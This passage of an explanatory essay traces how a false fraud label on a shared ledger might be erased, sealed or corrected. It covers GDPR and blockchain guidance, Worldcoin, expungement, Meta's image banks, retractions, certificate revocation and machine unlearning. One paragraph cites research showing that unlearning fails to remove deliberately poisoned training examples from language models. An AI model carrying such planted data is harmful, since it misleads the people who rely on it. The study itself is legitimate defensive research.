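| Writes an ordinary hash of the label | Generally insufficient on a public blockchain |
| Encrypts the label and later destroys the key | Reduces the risk, but the encrypted label remains personal data and the cipher will eventually fail |
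| Writes a keyed hash and stores the label elsewhere | Reduces the risk, but the hash counts as personal data |
| Writes a perfectly hiding commitment and stores the label elsewhere | After deletion of the label and the opening value, nobody can recover or recognise the label |
| Changes the block in every copy | Possible but very hard, and the original may survive in some copies |

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about encryption and hashing. The chapter on methods presents both as ways to reduce risk and recommends a keyed hash as one form of proof that data exist elsewhere. The chapter on rights advises against putting encrypted or hashed data on a blockchain because they are so difficult to erase or rectify. The two passages would be consistent if "hashed" in the chapter on rights meant only ordinary hashes, but the Board does not say so. A cautious designer would choose the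 commitment, the only method in the table that the Board does not warn about in this way.

The Board applies time limits to users' identifiers and to the contents of an entry, so Ana's account number would need a limit even if a commitment replaced her label. The Board would accept a limit as long as the chain's life only if the controller could justify it. Ana's ledger, which stores her number and label in plain text, goes against almost all of this advice.

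### The objections and the Board's answers

Much of the criticism in the Board's 2025 public consultation on its draft concerned the sentence about deleting a whole blockchain. Sobotka (2025), in *Formal Objection to EDPB Guidelines 02/2025*, called it a "Blockchain Kill Switch". Three lawyers, Çağlayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani (2025), in *Misaligned Frameworks*, endorsed a comparison with deleting the internet to protect privacy. They argued that erasing one large public chain would destroy the assets on it and might destabilise ordinary finance, because the two largest issuers of stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency) bought close to $40 billion of American government debt in 2024.

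Adan, an association of French digital-asset companies, made the legal case against deleting a blockchain. The right to erasure applies only in the situations listed in Article 17 of the GDPR, and it has exceptions. Article 23 also lets governments restrict it for purposes such as preventing crime. Investigators use the transaction histories on public chains to trace stolen money, so deleting a chain would remove evidence that other laws require firms to monitor.

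Adan correctly notes that the right to erasure is conditional. But once someone meets a condition and no exception applies, Article 17 doesn't exempt a controller for choosing a technology from which it can't delete data. Proportionality matters more when a regulator picks a remedy, because its orders must be proportionate. A regulator would struggle to defend ordering the deletion of Ethereum over one false label, but it might be able to justify ordering the twelve companies to retire their ledger. They could copy the valid entries to a new chain in a form that allows erasure, publish the old chain's final hash, and delete the old copies.

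A separate objection is that nobody is in charge of a public chain. The Board encourages the operators of such chains to form a consortium or other legal entity that could act as controller. Çağlayan Aksoy and colleagues reply that this is impossible. They cite estimates of about 83,000 Bitcoin nodes in January 2021 and roughly 50,000 in 2022, and add that the true number is unknown because many operators hide their location or refuse incoming connections. Adan compares nodes to network routers, which pass data on without deciding its purpose.

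The EDPB's report on the consultation answers some of this. It calls it a misreading to say that immutability overrides the GDPR or that decentralised chains are exempt from it. It defends the EDPB's preference for chains with controlled membership by saying they make it easier to assign responsibility. The EDPB also added a reference to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, as a possible aid that needs testing. The report does not separately answer the proportionality argument, and the final guidelines keep the sentence about deleting the whole chain.

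For verdicts, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Çağlayan Aksoy and colleagues want regulators to pursue the companies that build services on a chain and put personal data there. The Board addresses its advice to controllers planning to use a blockchain, which includes those companies. An issuer signs its verdicts, so somebody is always responsible for writing them, even on a chain that nobody runs. But a regulator that can fine the issuer still cannot make 50,000 strangers delete their copies of the entry, which is a reason to stop issuers from writing verdicts to public chains.

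Adan's suggestion that people who use a public blockchain choose to put their transactions on a public ledger doesn't carry over to verdicts. Ana never chose to appear on any ledger, and she could not have avoided it by reading the terms more carefully.

### World's register of unique people

A register can also have reason to refuse erasure if it works only when nobody can leave. World, formerly Worldcoin, issues a digital ID meant to prove that its holder is a human who has registered only once. A camera device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into an *iris code*, a string of zeros and ones. World's software compares the new code with every stored one and rejects the person as already registered if it finds one that is similar enough. Otherwise it stores the code and writes the user's public key, a number that serves as the World ID, to a blockchain.

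The resulting dispute concerned biometric codes, not mistaken verdicts, and World could have deleted them without breaking a blockchain, since BayLDA found that it kept them in an ordinary database. The case is useful because of World's defence, which told the authority that making storage depend on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. If people could withdraw their codes, they might register again to collect another payment in World's cryptocurrency, or return under a new ID to a service that had banned them.

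The authority did not accept that this required keeping everyone's code permanently. A person who deletes a code and registers again still has only one valid ID at a time. Temporary storage would be enough to discourage people from registering repeatedly for tokens worth about two dollars each. For bans, it suggested that World ask the connected services, before erasing a code, whether any of them had blocked the user, and keep the code only if one had. It argued that storing every code in advance puts all users under suspicion of misbehaving.

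BayLDA also reasoned that if World's interest in preventing double registration justified storage, it would justify storage for as long as the project existed. The authority contrasted this with a CJEU judgment of January 2024, which limited how long even the police may keep biometric data for fighting crime.

In May 2024, World had begun splitting each iris code into shares for two companies to process, and said that it had deleted the complete codes. It maintained that the shares were not personal data, so users had no right to have them erased. BayLDA found that World could reassemble the codes without much effort and that both companies used the same cloud provider. Splitting data protects it from theft, but the data is not erased if the holders can still reassemble it. The same is true of a fraud label whose key several companies share.

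In December 2024 the authority ordered World to erase the codes and shares it had collected through its European subsidiary since July 2023, to give users a way to have their data erased, and to ask for explicit consent before storing them. It set a penalty of 50,000 euros for each main order that World failed to carry out. BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) reports that the company had announced an appeal. DL News later reported that the company had filed it and said it no longer had the iris codes. The appeal matters because the deadlines start when the decision becomes final.

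In August 2023, thousands of people queued in Nairobi to have their eyes scanned for tokens worth about 8,000 shillings. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled the collection unlawful and ordered World's parent company, Tools for Humanity, to delete the data under the supervision of the country's data protection commissioner. Nairobi Law Monthly (2026) reports that the commissioner's office confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, and Kagonye (2026), in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, quotes the notice. The deletion shows that such a register can drop a whole country's users, but it doesn't test World's main argument, which was about individuals who leave and come back.

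World's system also produces verdicts. BayLDA points out that biometric comparison always has some error rate, and that software could wrongly reject a newcomer as already registered. If many services required a World ID, that person would lose access to all of them. Erasure would be an odd remedy, because the code that caused the false match belongs to someone else, who is entitled to be in the register. Instead, World would have to record that the two codes belong to different people.

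The check at the moment of erasure is worth copying for fraud ledgers. World said it needed everyone's data because a few people might abuse the system, and the authority replied that World should identify those few before refusing to erase anything. By the same logic, the payment company could refuse to erase a customer's label if it has evidence against that customer, but not because some customers commit fraud.

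### Why a withdrawn label can still do harm

If a lender sees that a company labelled Ana "probable fraud" and later withdrew the label, it may still refuse her, and not necessarily out of prejudice. The invented screening system shows why. Among a million people, it correctly labelled 4,500, wrongly labelled 9,950, and missed 500 who were guilty. Suppose a tenth of all labelled people challenge their label, and reviewers clear 80% of the innocent challengers and mistakenly clear 10% of the guilty ones. The reviewers would then withdraw 796 labels correctly and 45 by mistake.

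| Group | People | In the category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never labelled | 985,550 | 500 | 0.05% |
| Label withdrawn | 841 | 45 | 5.4% |
| Label still in force | 13,609 | 4,455 | 32.7% |

About 95% of the people with a withdrawn label are innocent, but as a group they still have roughly a hundred times the risk of people who never had one. A lender that refuses anyone above a 1% risk would turn away all 841, including Ana, even though she had won her challenge.

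If the issuer erased the withdrawn labels, these 841 people would join everyone else without a label, and the risk in that group would rise only from 0.051% to 0.055%. Lenders would accept 796 innocent people and 45 others they would have preferred to refuse. Accepting those 45 has a cost for lenders, which grows quickly if reviewers are easy to fool. With careful review, the cost is small compared with the benefit to the people the issuer wrongly accused.

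A rule could instead forbid lenders to consider withdrawn labels, but it would be hard to enforce. A lender's model can use the existence of an old entry as one input among hundreds, and neither Ana nor a regulator would easily notice.

### What happens when courts remove criminal records

Legal systems have more experience hiding true accusations than false ones. *Expungement* removes a finding from a person's record so that it no longer counts against them. Many American states allow it for some convictions, mostly minor or old ones.

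J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, used Michigan's records to study who obtains expungement and what happens to them afterward. At the time, Michigan required people to wait five years and then apply to a court, with fingerprints, a fee and usually a hearing. Only 6.5% of those eligible obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. Those who did had low rates of later crime. Within a year, their wages were on average more than 22% higher than expected from their earlier path, mainly because people without jobs found work and people with very little work found more.

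The wage figure probably overstates what expungement alone achieves. People may apply when they are already looking for a better job, and some would have found one anyway. Amanda Agan and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied laws that remove existing records and found no improvement in employment on average. They suggest that a record damages a career early, in ways that later removal cannot easily undo. The exception was work through gig platforms, which often run a background check but hold no interview.

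That exception matches Ana's situation most closely. A lender's software that looks up a ledger resembles a platform that checks a database and never meets the applicant. Removing a recorded entry should help most where the decision depends almost entirely on it. Timing also matters, because if a label stays for three years before somebody erases it, Ana may already have lost a home or a job.

The low uptake is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened otherwise. If 6.5% of the people with one of the 9,950 wrong labels obtained erasure, the issuer would remove about 650 labels. Michigan has since addressed low uptake by setting aside many older convictions without an application, beginning in April 2023.

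Most people who obtain expungement of a conviction did commit the offence, and society decides to stop holding it against them. The case for removing a label that falsely accuses someone is stronger, because the public has no claim to know about an offence that never happened.

### Why someone may need the mistake

If Ana sues the payment company, she has to show that it labelled her, when, and which lenders read the entry. If the company has erased everything, her only evidence may be a refusal letter that mentions "information from a third party".

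She may not need the ledger for this. Her entry carries the company's digital signature, so her own copy proves that the company issued the label. She should therefore use her right of access and ask who received the data before she demands erasure. Under Article 18, if the company processed her data unlawfully, she can oppose erasure and ask the company to restrict their use instead. She can also have it keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim.

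These options help only people who know about their label, and most people on the Dutch tax authority's fraud list did not. If the authority had erased the list without telling them when it switched it off, it would have protected them from further harm but also destroyed the proof of what it had done to them. An issuer that erases wrong labels on its own initiative should therefore first tell the people concerned and offer them a copy.

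Auditors also need to see the mistakes. If the issuer in the invented example erases all 841 withdrawn labels, its record contains only verdicts that it still defends, and nobody can check whether its count of withdrawals is accurate. Even an accurate count would hide patterns in the errors. An auditor who could read the cases might discover that the classifier keeps wrongly flagging people who collect money for a group, and that the company could fix this with one change.

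An auditor doesn't usually need names, so the company can strip them out. But anyone at the school would still recognise thirty equal payments over one weekend, followed by a transfer to a coach firm. The company would have to blur the dates and amounts too, which would also blur the pattern the auditor is looking for.

### The medical model

American medical records, unlike expunged records, keep the mistake and attach the correction. Under the privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a patient can ask a hospital or insurer to amend a record. The hospital or insurer has 60 days to act and can extend this once by 30 days. If it agrees, it must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it, but it need not delete the original.

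The hospital can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, or if someone else created it and is still available to amend it. It must give its reasons in writing. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital may add a rebuttal. The hospital must link these documents to the disputed record and include them, or an accurate summary of them, whenever it later discloses that record.

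Marking an error instead of erasing it works in medicine because a later doctor is trying to help the patient, has time to read a note, and may need the withdrawn diagnosis to make sense of the treatment that followed. A lender reads Ana's file to decide whether to avoid her, often with software that doesn't process the note. Keeping the mistake visible therefore harms her, even though the correction is as clear in her file as in the patient's.

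Whether an annotation is enough depends on whether the particular reader needs the history for the task, and the type of organisation doesn't entirely settle that. A life insurer that obtained the same medical file might hold the withdrawn diagnosis against the patient, much as a lender might hold Ana's label against her.

### Sealing

A middle course is to *seal* the entry, hiding it from everyone who makes decisions about the person while keeping it for the person and for auditors. Michigan's expungement is a form of sealing. The state police keep a non-public record of the conviction. The convicted person can obtain a copy, and courts, prosecutors and law enforcement agencies can consult the record for purposes listed in the statute, such as sentencing for a later offence. The statute makes it an offence for most others who know about the conviction to reveal it.

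| Treatment of Ana's label | What a lender finds | Can Ana prove what happened? | Can an auditor study the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling entry | The label and its withdrawal | Yes | Yes |
| Sealing | Nothing | Yes, if the keeper gives her access | Yes |
| Erasure after she receives a signed copy | Nothing | Yes, but she may not know who read it | Only from anonymised data that the company kept |
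| Erasure without a copy | Nothing | Only with other evidence, such as a lender's letter | Only from anonymised data that the company kept |

Sealing helps Ana only if lenders get the same answer about her as about someone who was never labeled. If the software replied "sealed", lenders would learn to treat that word as they treat "withdrawn". Michigan's exception for courts would also need adjusting, because a judge may have a reason to look at an old conviction, but nobody has a reason to hold a false accusation against Ana.

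The main danger is that the company keeps using what it has hidden. In July 2026 the German broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA still stored millions of records that it should have deleted. In *‘Shadow database’ scandal* (2026), the data protection group noyb says that SCHUFA hides old data, such as settled debts, from consumers, uses them to test credit scores for its customers, and refuses to give people a copy when they ask for their data. noyb is a party to the dispute. It has sent SCHUFA a formal warning and announced that it would seek an injunction, and it is collecting names for a possible class action.

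SCHUFA rejects the accusation and published its own account on 24 July, as PPC Land's *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers* (2026) reports. One argument in its favour, explained in banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database*, is that banks need historical data to test new scoring methods and anonymised data would not do, though the article describes the legality as unsettled. Testing a score does not itself deny anyone a loan, and better tests could reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

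But if noyb's description is accurate, SCHUFA could use the hidden data while the people they described could not see them, which is the reverse of what makes sealing acceptable. Ana should be able to see a sealed fraud label on request, but the staff who build and sell the classifier should not. Someone other than the issuer should hold the label, with a log of every access. Sealing also needs an end date, for example when the time limit for a lawsuit has passed and the auditors have finished, or else it amounts to keeping everything forever.

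For future entries, each issuer could write only a cryptographic commitment to the ledger. When it withdrew a label, it would give the text and the opening value to an independent custodian and delete its own copies. The custodian could later show a court that the text matches the ledger entry. Lenders that had already checked the label would also have to delete their copies.

Her existing entry can't be sealed this way, because each of the twelve companies can read it in its own copy. To seal it properly, they would have to remove it from the chain, which is most of the work of erasing it.

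## How does a correction reach the copies?

Suppose that in September the payment company accepts the coach firm's invoice, and the twelve companies delete "probable fraud" from every copy of the ledger. Other companies have been acting on the label since March, and four of its effects remain after the deletion.

Some companies have copies. A lender looked Ana up in April and saved the label in its own customer file, which its staff open before the ledger. The staffing agency exported the whole list to a spreadsheet.

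Other systems have used the wrong verdict to produce *later verdicts*. An online marketplace scores its sellers and suspends anyone above 60 points. Ana had 20 points, the label added 45, and the marketplace suspended her. It recalculates a score after each sale, but a suspended seller makes no sales, so her score stays at 65 even after the label is removed. The marketplace has also sent that score to an insurer that does not know about the payment company.

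Correcting a record doesn't always undo the decisions based on it. The lender refused Ana's loan in April, and the agency gave the job she wanted to someone else in May. The lender can reconsider, but the job is gone, and at best she can claim compensation for it.

Finally, the payment company retrains its classifier every June on the past year's labels, so Ana's label is now part of a *trained model*. One label among thousands hardly affects how the classifier treats her, but it makes the classifier slightly more likely to flag other people who collect money for a group. That could harm a football coach, for example, who doesn't know her label exists.

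### The duty to tell recipients

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that corrects, erases or restricts data to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The controller must do this without being asked, whereas an American credit bureau notifies only the recent recipients that the consumer names. If Ana asks, the company must also tell her who the recipients are. In a case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held in January 2023 that people using their right of access are normally entitled to the recipients' names, not just categories such as "lenders". Ana can then write to each recipient herself.

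If a controller has made data public and must erase it, Article 17(2) requires the controller to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies erased. This matters for public blockchains, where nobody knows who has read an entry and the Article 19 duty may be impossible to carry out. But Article 17(2) does not apply to corrections.

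A Belgian case shows why a correction may have to go both to the company that supplied the data and to those that received it. A man asked the telephone company Proximus to leave his number out of its directories. Proximus did so, but a later routine update from his operator, Telenet, did not mark the number as private, and Proximus's software listed him again. Proximus had also passed the number to other directories. In October 2022 the CJEU held that Proximus had to inform both Telenet and the companies that had received the number, and take reasonable steps to tell search engines. By the same reasoning, if the marketplace discovers that Ana's label is wrong, it needs to tell the payment company as well as the insurer, because the payment company's next update could otherwise bring the label back.

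These duties cover only notification, and neither article requires anyone to reopen a decision or retrain a model. A lender that receives the notice is itself a controller and must keep its data accurate, but it makes its own judgement and may disagree with the correction. A correction is also less likely to reach copies further along a chain. If each company has a 90% chance of applying it and passing it on, a copy three steps away has only a 73% chance of changing (0.9³). The insurer is even harder to reach because it holds a score, not the label. It will receive a notice only if the marketplace recalculates the score and treats that as a correction of its own.

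### The Colombian police cartoon

Meta has the technology to apply a correction everywhere on its platforms at once, but failed to do so in a case from 2022. It keeps *banks* of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules. Software converts each image to a hash and compares posts with the bank. Depending on the settings, it can remove every match, including posts that are years old. One reviewer's mistake can therefore cause thousands of removals.

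In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest, with three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added it to an image bank for criminal organisations. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters that bank. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. The case then reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

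The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users had appealed against removals of the same image, and 210 (98%) had won. Each successful appeal concerned one post, and none led Meta to take the image out of the bank, so the software kept treating the cartoon as banned even though reviewers repeatedly found it harmless.

Meta had an alert for this situation, and the number of removals and successful appeals triggered it at about the time Meta removed the user's post. The alert went to an engineering team, but a month later nobody had reviewed the bank entry, and the Oversight Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for reviewing it. Meta corrected the bank, restored the remaining posts and withdrew the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board took up the case. Meta also barred the Board from publishing the total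 number of removals.

The evidence was clear long before the 215th appeal. About 30% of internal complaints to large platforms in the EU succeed. If appeals against a correctly banked image succeeded at that rate, the chance that its first ten would all succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Ten successful appeals in a row would be reason enough to check an entry, even in a bank of a million images, where about six correct entries would have the same record by chance.

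The Board recommended that Meta reassess images with many successful appeals, limit how long a reassessment can take, and publish the error rates of its banks. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* accepted the first two in part but refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for a single component would mislead the public. It said some teams already had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals, and that more would adopt it. Staff also move harmless images to "ignore" banks so the software does not flag them again.

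Progress after that was slow. In May, Meta (2023) reported real-time alerts for some types of violation and periodic clean-ups of the banks. In November, Meta (2023) marked the first recommendation as complete after setting up a working group, but postponed the time limit because each bank had its own rules. It marked the time limit as complete only in its report on the second half of 2025. According to Meta, a spike in matches for a banked image now pauses enforcement until someone reviews it, and enforcement stops permanently if the review misses its deadline.

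This reverses what happened to the cartoon, which stayed banned because nobody looked at it. It also creates a new risk, because people could upload a rightly banned video thousands of times to cause a spike and hope that reviewers are too busy to respond. Meta may have a safeguard against this, but it gave the Board its guidance confidentially and has published neither the deadline nor any results. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying it has cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, but that figure covers all enforcement, not just the banks, and Meta has also reduced how much it enforces.

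If Ana persuades one lender to overrule the label in her ledger, she is in the same position as the 210 users who got back only their own posts.

### Retracted scientific papers

When a scientific journal finds that a paper is unsound, it usually publishes a retraction notice and marks the paper as retracted, but leaves it available. A retraction is in effect a cancelling entry, and researchers have measured how many later readers take notice of it.

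In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) made the largest count, searching the full text of about two million open-access biomedical articles. They found 13,252 passages that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of these (5.4%) mentioned the retraction, and authors cited the papers in much the same way as before the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider counted passages, so an article that cites a retracted paper in three passages and mentions the retraction in one of them adds one acknowledgement and two omissions. The smaller studies they reviewed mostly found similar rates, except for famous cases.

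| Retracted work | Later citations that mention the retraction |
|---|---|
| 54 papers on a radiology method | 6 of 559 (1%) |
| 81 dentistry papers | 37 of 685 (5%) |
| 47 radiation oncology papers | 27 of 407 (7%) |
| Two papers on Covid-19 | 95 of 200 (48%) |
| Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, 2005–2010 | 123 of 322 (38%) |
| The same paper, 2011–2018 | 360 of 502 (72%) |

*The Lancet* partly retracted Wakefield's paper in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010, amid worldwide news coverage, but more than a quarter of later citations did not mention the retraction. No newspaper will report that Ana's label was a mistake, so the figures for dentistry are probably a better guide to how far a correction to her label would spread.

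Retraction does have an effect. One study in the same review compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 papers, and citations fell for 240 of them, although papers also lose citations as they age. But many retracted papers are still cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that 212 of 397 retracted papers (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* gives a higher rate for research on brain and spinal tumours, 462 of 515 papers (90%), though that may include citations from articles submitted before the retraction. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found that 47% of the citations of retracted nursing papers came at least a year after retraction.

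*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) describes two ways an article can end up citing a retracted paper without saying so. An editor may cite the paper before it is retracted, and nobody updates the article afterward. Or an editor may add the paper after its retraction without mentioning it. The lender that saved Ana's label in April made the first kind of mistake. A lender that looks her up in October and stops reading at "probable fraud" would make the second. A notice to past recipients could help with the saved copy, but it would not reach a company that had never looked her up.

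Lack of information explains only part of the problem. OpenAlex, a free index of scientific literature, had flagged 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so an author who looked there would usually have found out. Other databases are less consistent. Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers, reports a study by Schneider, Lee, Zheng and Salami of 49,924 publications that at least one of four databases listed as retracted. All four agreed on only 3%. Some of the disagreement must arise because the databases cover different journals, but an author who checks only one can still miss a retraction. Authors also don't have to check, because a citation to a retracted paper works the same as any other.

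Errors also spread to work that never cites the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of 35 articles that had used a retracted paper's methods or results. Of the 161 articles it examined that cited those 35, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that found greater harm to papers citing a retracted one indirectly than to those citing it directly. The insurer that holds Ana's 65 points is in the same position as those 23 articles. It could trace the problem only if the marketplace had recorded which verdicts went into the score.

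### Website certificates

A similar problem arises every time someone opens a page in a web browser. A website's *certificate* is a signed file, issued by a company called a certificate authority, which states that a cryptographic key belongs to a web address. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's address, the criminal can run a convincing copy of the bank's site.

Certificate authorities publish certificates in append-only logs, so that the owner of an address can see every certificate issued for it. Chrome has required this since 2018. The logs help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the company Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its systems. The certificates were in the public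 logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring missed them, and the company learned of them only in September 2025.

The authority *revokes* such a certificate by adding its serial number to a separate list of certificates that browsers should reject. The certificate stays in the permanent log as proof of what the authority did. In Ana's ledger, a single entry both proves what was done and determines what happens next.

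One way for a browser to get the current status of a site's certificate is to query the authority each time someone opens the site, using a system called OCSP. The answer is recent, but the authority learns which sites people visit, and the query slows the page down. The worst weakness is that most browsers open the page even if no answer arrives, since otherwise a fault at one authority would block thousands of legitimate sites. A criminal who can divert someone to a false site can usually block the query too, so the check tends to fail in the situation it is meant for.

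The alternative is to send browsers the list of revoked certificates in advance. Then nobody learns which sites a person visits, and an attacker gains nothing by blocking a query. The lists can contain millions of entries, so Firefox compresses them with a system called CRLite. Its original design used a filter, a compact table that matches every revoked certificate but also a few valid ones by accident.

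Suppose there are 10,000 revoked certificates and a million valid ones, and the filter wrongly matches 10,000 (1%) of the valid ones. A second filter contains those 10,000, and it wrongly matches about 100 of the revoked certificates. A third filter contains those 100, and after a few more rounds no wrong matches are left. A browser checks the filters in order until one of them fails to match. The method works only because the permanent public logs list nearly every certificate, including those issued by mistake, so the designers can test the filters against all of them in advance and produce a complete correction list.

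In 2025 much of the web moved from queries to lists. In April, Firefox began using CRLite, which downloads about 300 kilobytes of data a day to each user's browser. On 6 August, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit and the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service, which had answered about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason.

The industry is also making certificates expire sooner, to rely less on revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages. If the owner of an address discovers a false certificate at a random point in its lifetime, and the revocation never reaches any browser, the certificate will stay usable after that for half its lifetime on average.

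| Rule | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |
| Optional six-day certificates from Let's Encrypt | 6 days | 3 days |

The six-day certificates don't include a way to check for revocation at all, because they expire before most corrections would take effect.

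Browsers apply corrections more reliably than scientists do, probably because a browser checks for a correction before it shows a page, whereas an author can cite a paper without checking. Other differences may also matter, since a handful of companies write nearly all browsers and can impose a rule on everyone, and a check takes milliseconds. But Meta's banks also suggest that automatic checking helps. Its software compares posts with the current bank, so deleting the cartoon's entry would have immediately prevented further removals.

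The twelve companies could copy this arrangement by agreeing that no member may act on a saved label and that each must check a list of labels currently in force on the day it makes a decision. If Ana were simply absent from that list, she would look like anyone else. Sending every member the full list in advance would also stop the payment company from learning when she applies for a loan, though a lender could still keep old lists and compare them. It is just as important that a lender that can't obtain the current list ignore its saved label or wait, because trusting the old copy by default would repeat the weakness of OCSP.

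Labels that expire quickly could protect her even from a lender that never receives the correction. Each label would lapse after 30 days unless the payment company renewed it, and the lender's software would ignore expired labels. To renew a label, the company would have to do more than rerun the classifier. For example, an employee might have to confirm that the company had looked for an innocent explanation.

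Neither method undoes what happened before the correction. Revoking a certificate today does not help someone who gave a password to a false site yesterday, and a current list does not reopen Ana's refused loan. To reach past decisions like hers, the ledger would need to log which members read her label and when, so that the payment company could ask each of them to reconsider. Meta could restore the Colombian posts and withdraw the penalties because it knew which removals the bank entry had caused.

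### Models trained on wrong labels

A correction is hardest to apply to a trained model, because most models have no separate entry for Ana. Training adjusts many of the model's numbers a little for each example, so the effect of her label is spread across them.

A simple classifier shows what correcting Ana's label would achieve. When a football coach collects money for a tournament, the classifier finds the five past accounts most similar to the coach's and takes a majority vote of their labels. Three are labelled "fraud", Ana's and those of two real thieves, and the other two belong to honest customers, so the coach is flagged by three votes to two. If the company deletes Ana's example, the sixth most similar account takes its place, and if that belongs to another thief, the coach is still flagged. If the company instead changes Ana's label to "cleared", the vote is three to two in the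 coach's favour.

A corrected label therefore helps the next person with an innocent but unusual account more than a deleted one would. Ana might still reasonably insist on erasure, because correcting the label would require the company to keep using the details of her payments after wrongly accusing her.

With a larger model, the reliable method is to retrain it on the corrected data, which can be expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the training data in advance, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions by vote. With twenty parts, removing Ana's label means retraining only the one model that used it. But each model learns from less data, so the combined result can be less accurate.

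Methods that need less computation, known as *approximate unlearning*, adjust the finished model with a small amount of further training. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) planted corrupted examples in the training data of image classifiers and language models. They then tried several of these methods, and none reliably removed the examples' influence, even with a large amount of computation. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that information that seemed to have been removed from language models often returned after a little more training. Deliberately planted examples may be harder to remove than honest mistakes, so the first result may not fully apply to fraud labels.

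Even full retraining corrects only the errors that the company knows about. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, found that retraining without the known corrupted examples did little unless developers had found most of them. In the invented screening system, challenges reduced the share of wrong labels only from 69% to 67%, so a classifier trained on the corrected record would learn from almost the same mistakes as one trained on the original. The company would have to review its labels systematically, including those that nobody had challenged, before retraining.

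Compilers of training data often miss corrections that are already public. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three. In health and biology, it contained nearly half of the retracted papers. Their presence doesn't show that any model repeats their findings. Comparing the collection with a list of retractions would have caught many of them before training, when they are easy to remove.

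Regulators can order more drastic measures. In December 2024 the EDPB advised that if a company has developed a model with unlawfully processed personal data, national authorities may order it to erase the data or, if necessary, the model itself. The American FTC had already taken a similar step against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, leading staff to follow or publicly accuse some of them. Under a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell third parties that had received them to do the same, though this did not undo the accusations.

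Ana doesn't have to wait for a new model, because the payment company can add her to its list of cleared cases in a minute, which stops the label from returning. The football coach is not on the list and will benefit only when the company corrects the labels its classifier learns from.

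## What must an automated oversight system be able to correct?

The football coach can't complain about a label he doesn't know exists, so he depends on the payment company to find its own mistake. In 2026, a fault at the chat platform Discord showed that a single fault can affect many people and that a company can correct all the resulting errors at once.

Discord's software compares uploaded images with known images of child abuse. When it finds a similar one, it should pause the upload until an employee has reviewed it. Instead it banned people over harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft screenshots, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*. 楊 (2026), in *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封*, describes two faults. One skipped the pause and permanently banned the account. The other kept the ban in place after an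 employee had cleared the image. About 8,200 people lost their accounts between May and early July, and another 200 did in a single weekend.

Discord then said it had lifted all the bans and should have noticed the problem sooner. In a note attached to a post about the incident, users disputed that everyone got their account back.

### What appeal did other banned users have?

On 28 November 2026 Google locked Noah Dunnagan, a software developer, out of his e-mail, photos and other services. Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that Google told him a computer program might have created the account, and that senior staff restored it after spotting the error. Sharma's (2026) *A Google account ban just went viral* quotes Google as calling the ban "a mistake on our part" by its anti-hijacking systems. Google is now extending text-message checks so that more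 people can recover suspended accounts themselves. This helps someone whom the software took for a bot, because that person only has to prove who they are, but it would not help Ana, whose identity nobody doubts.

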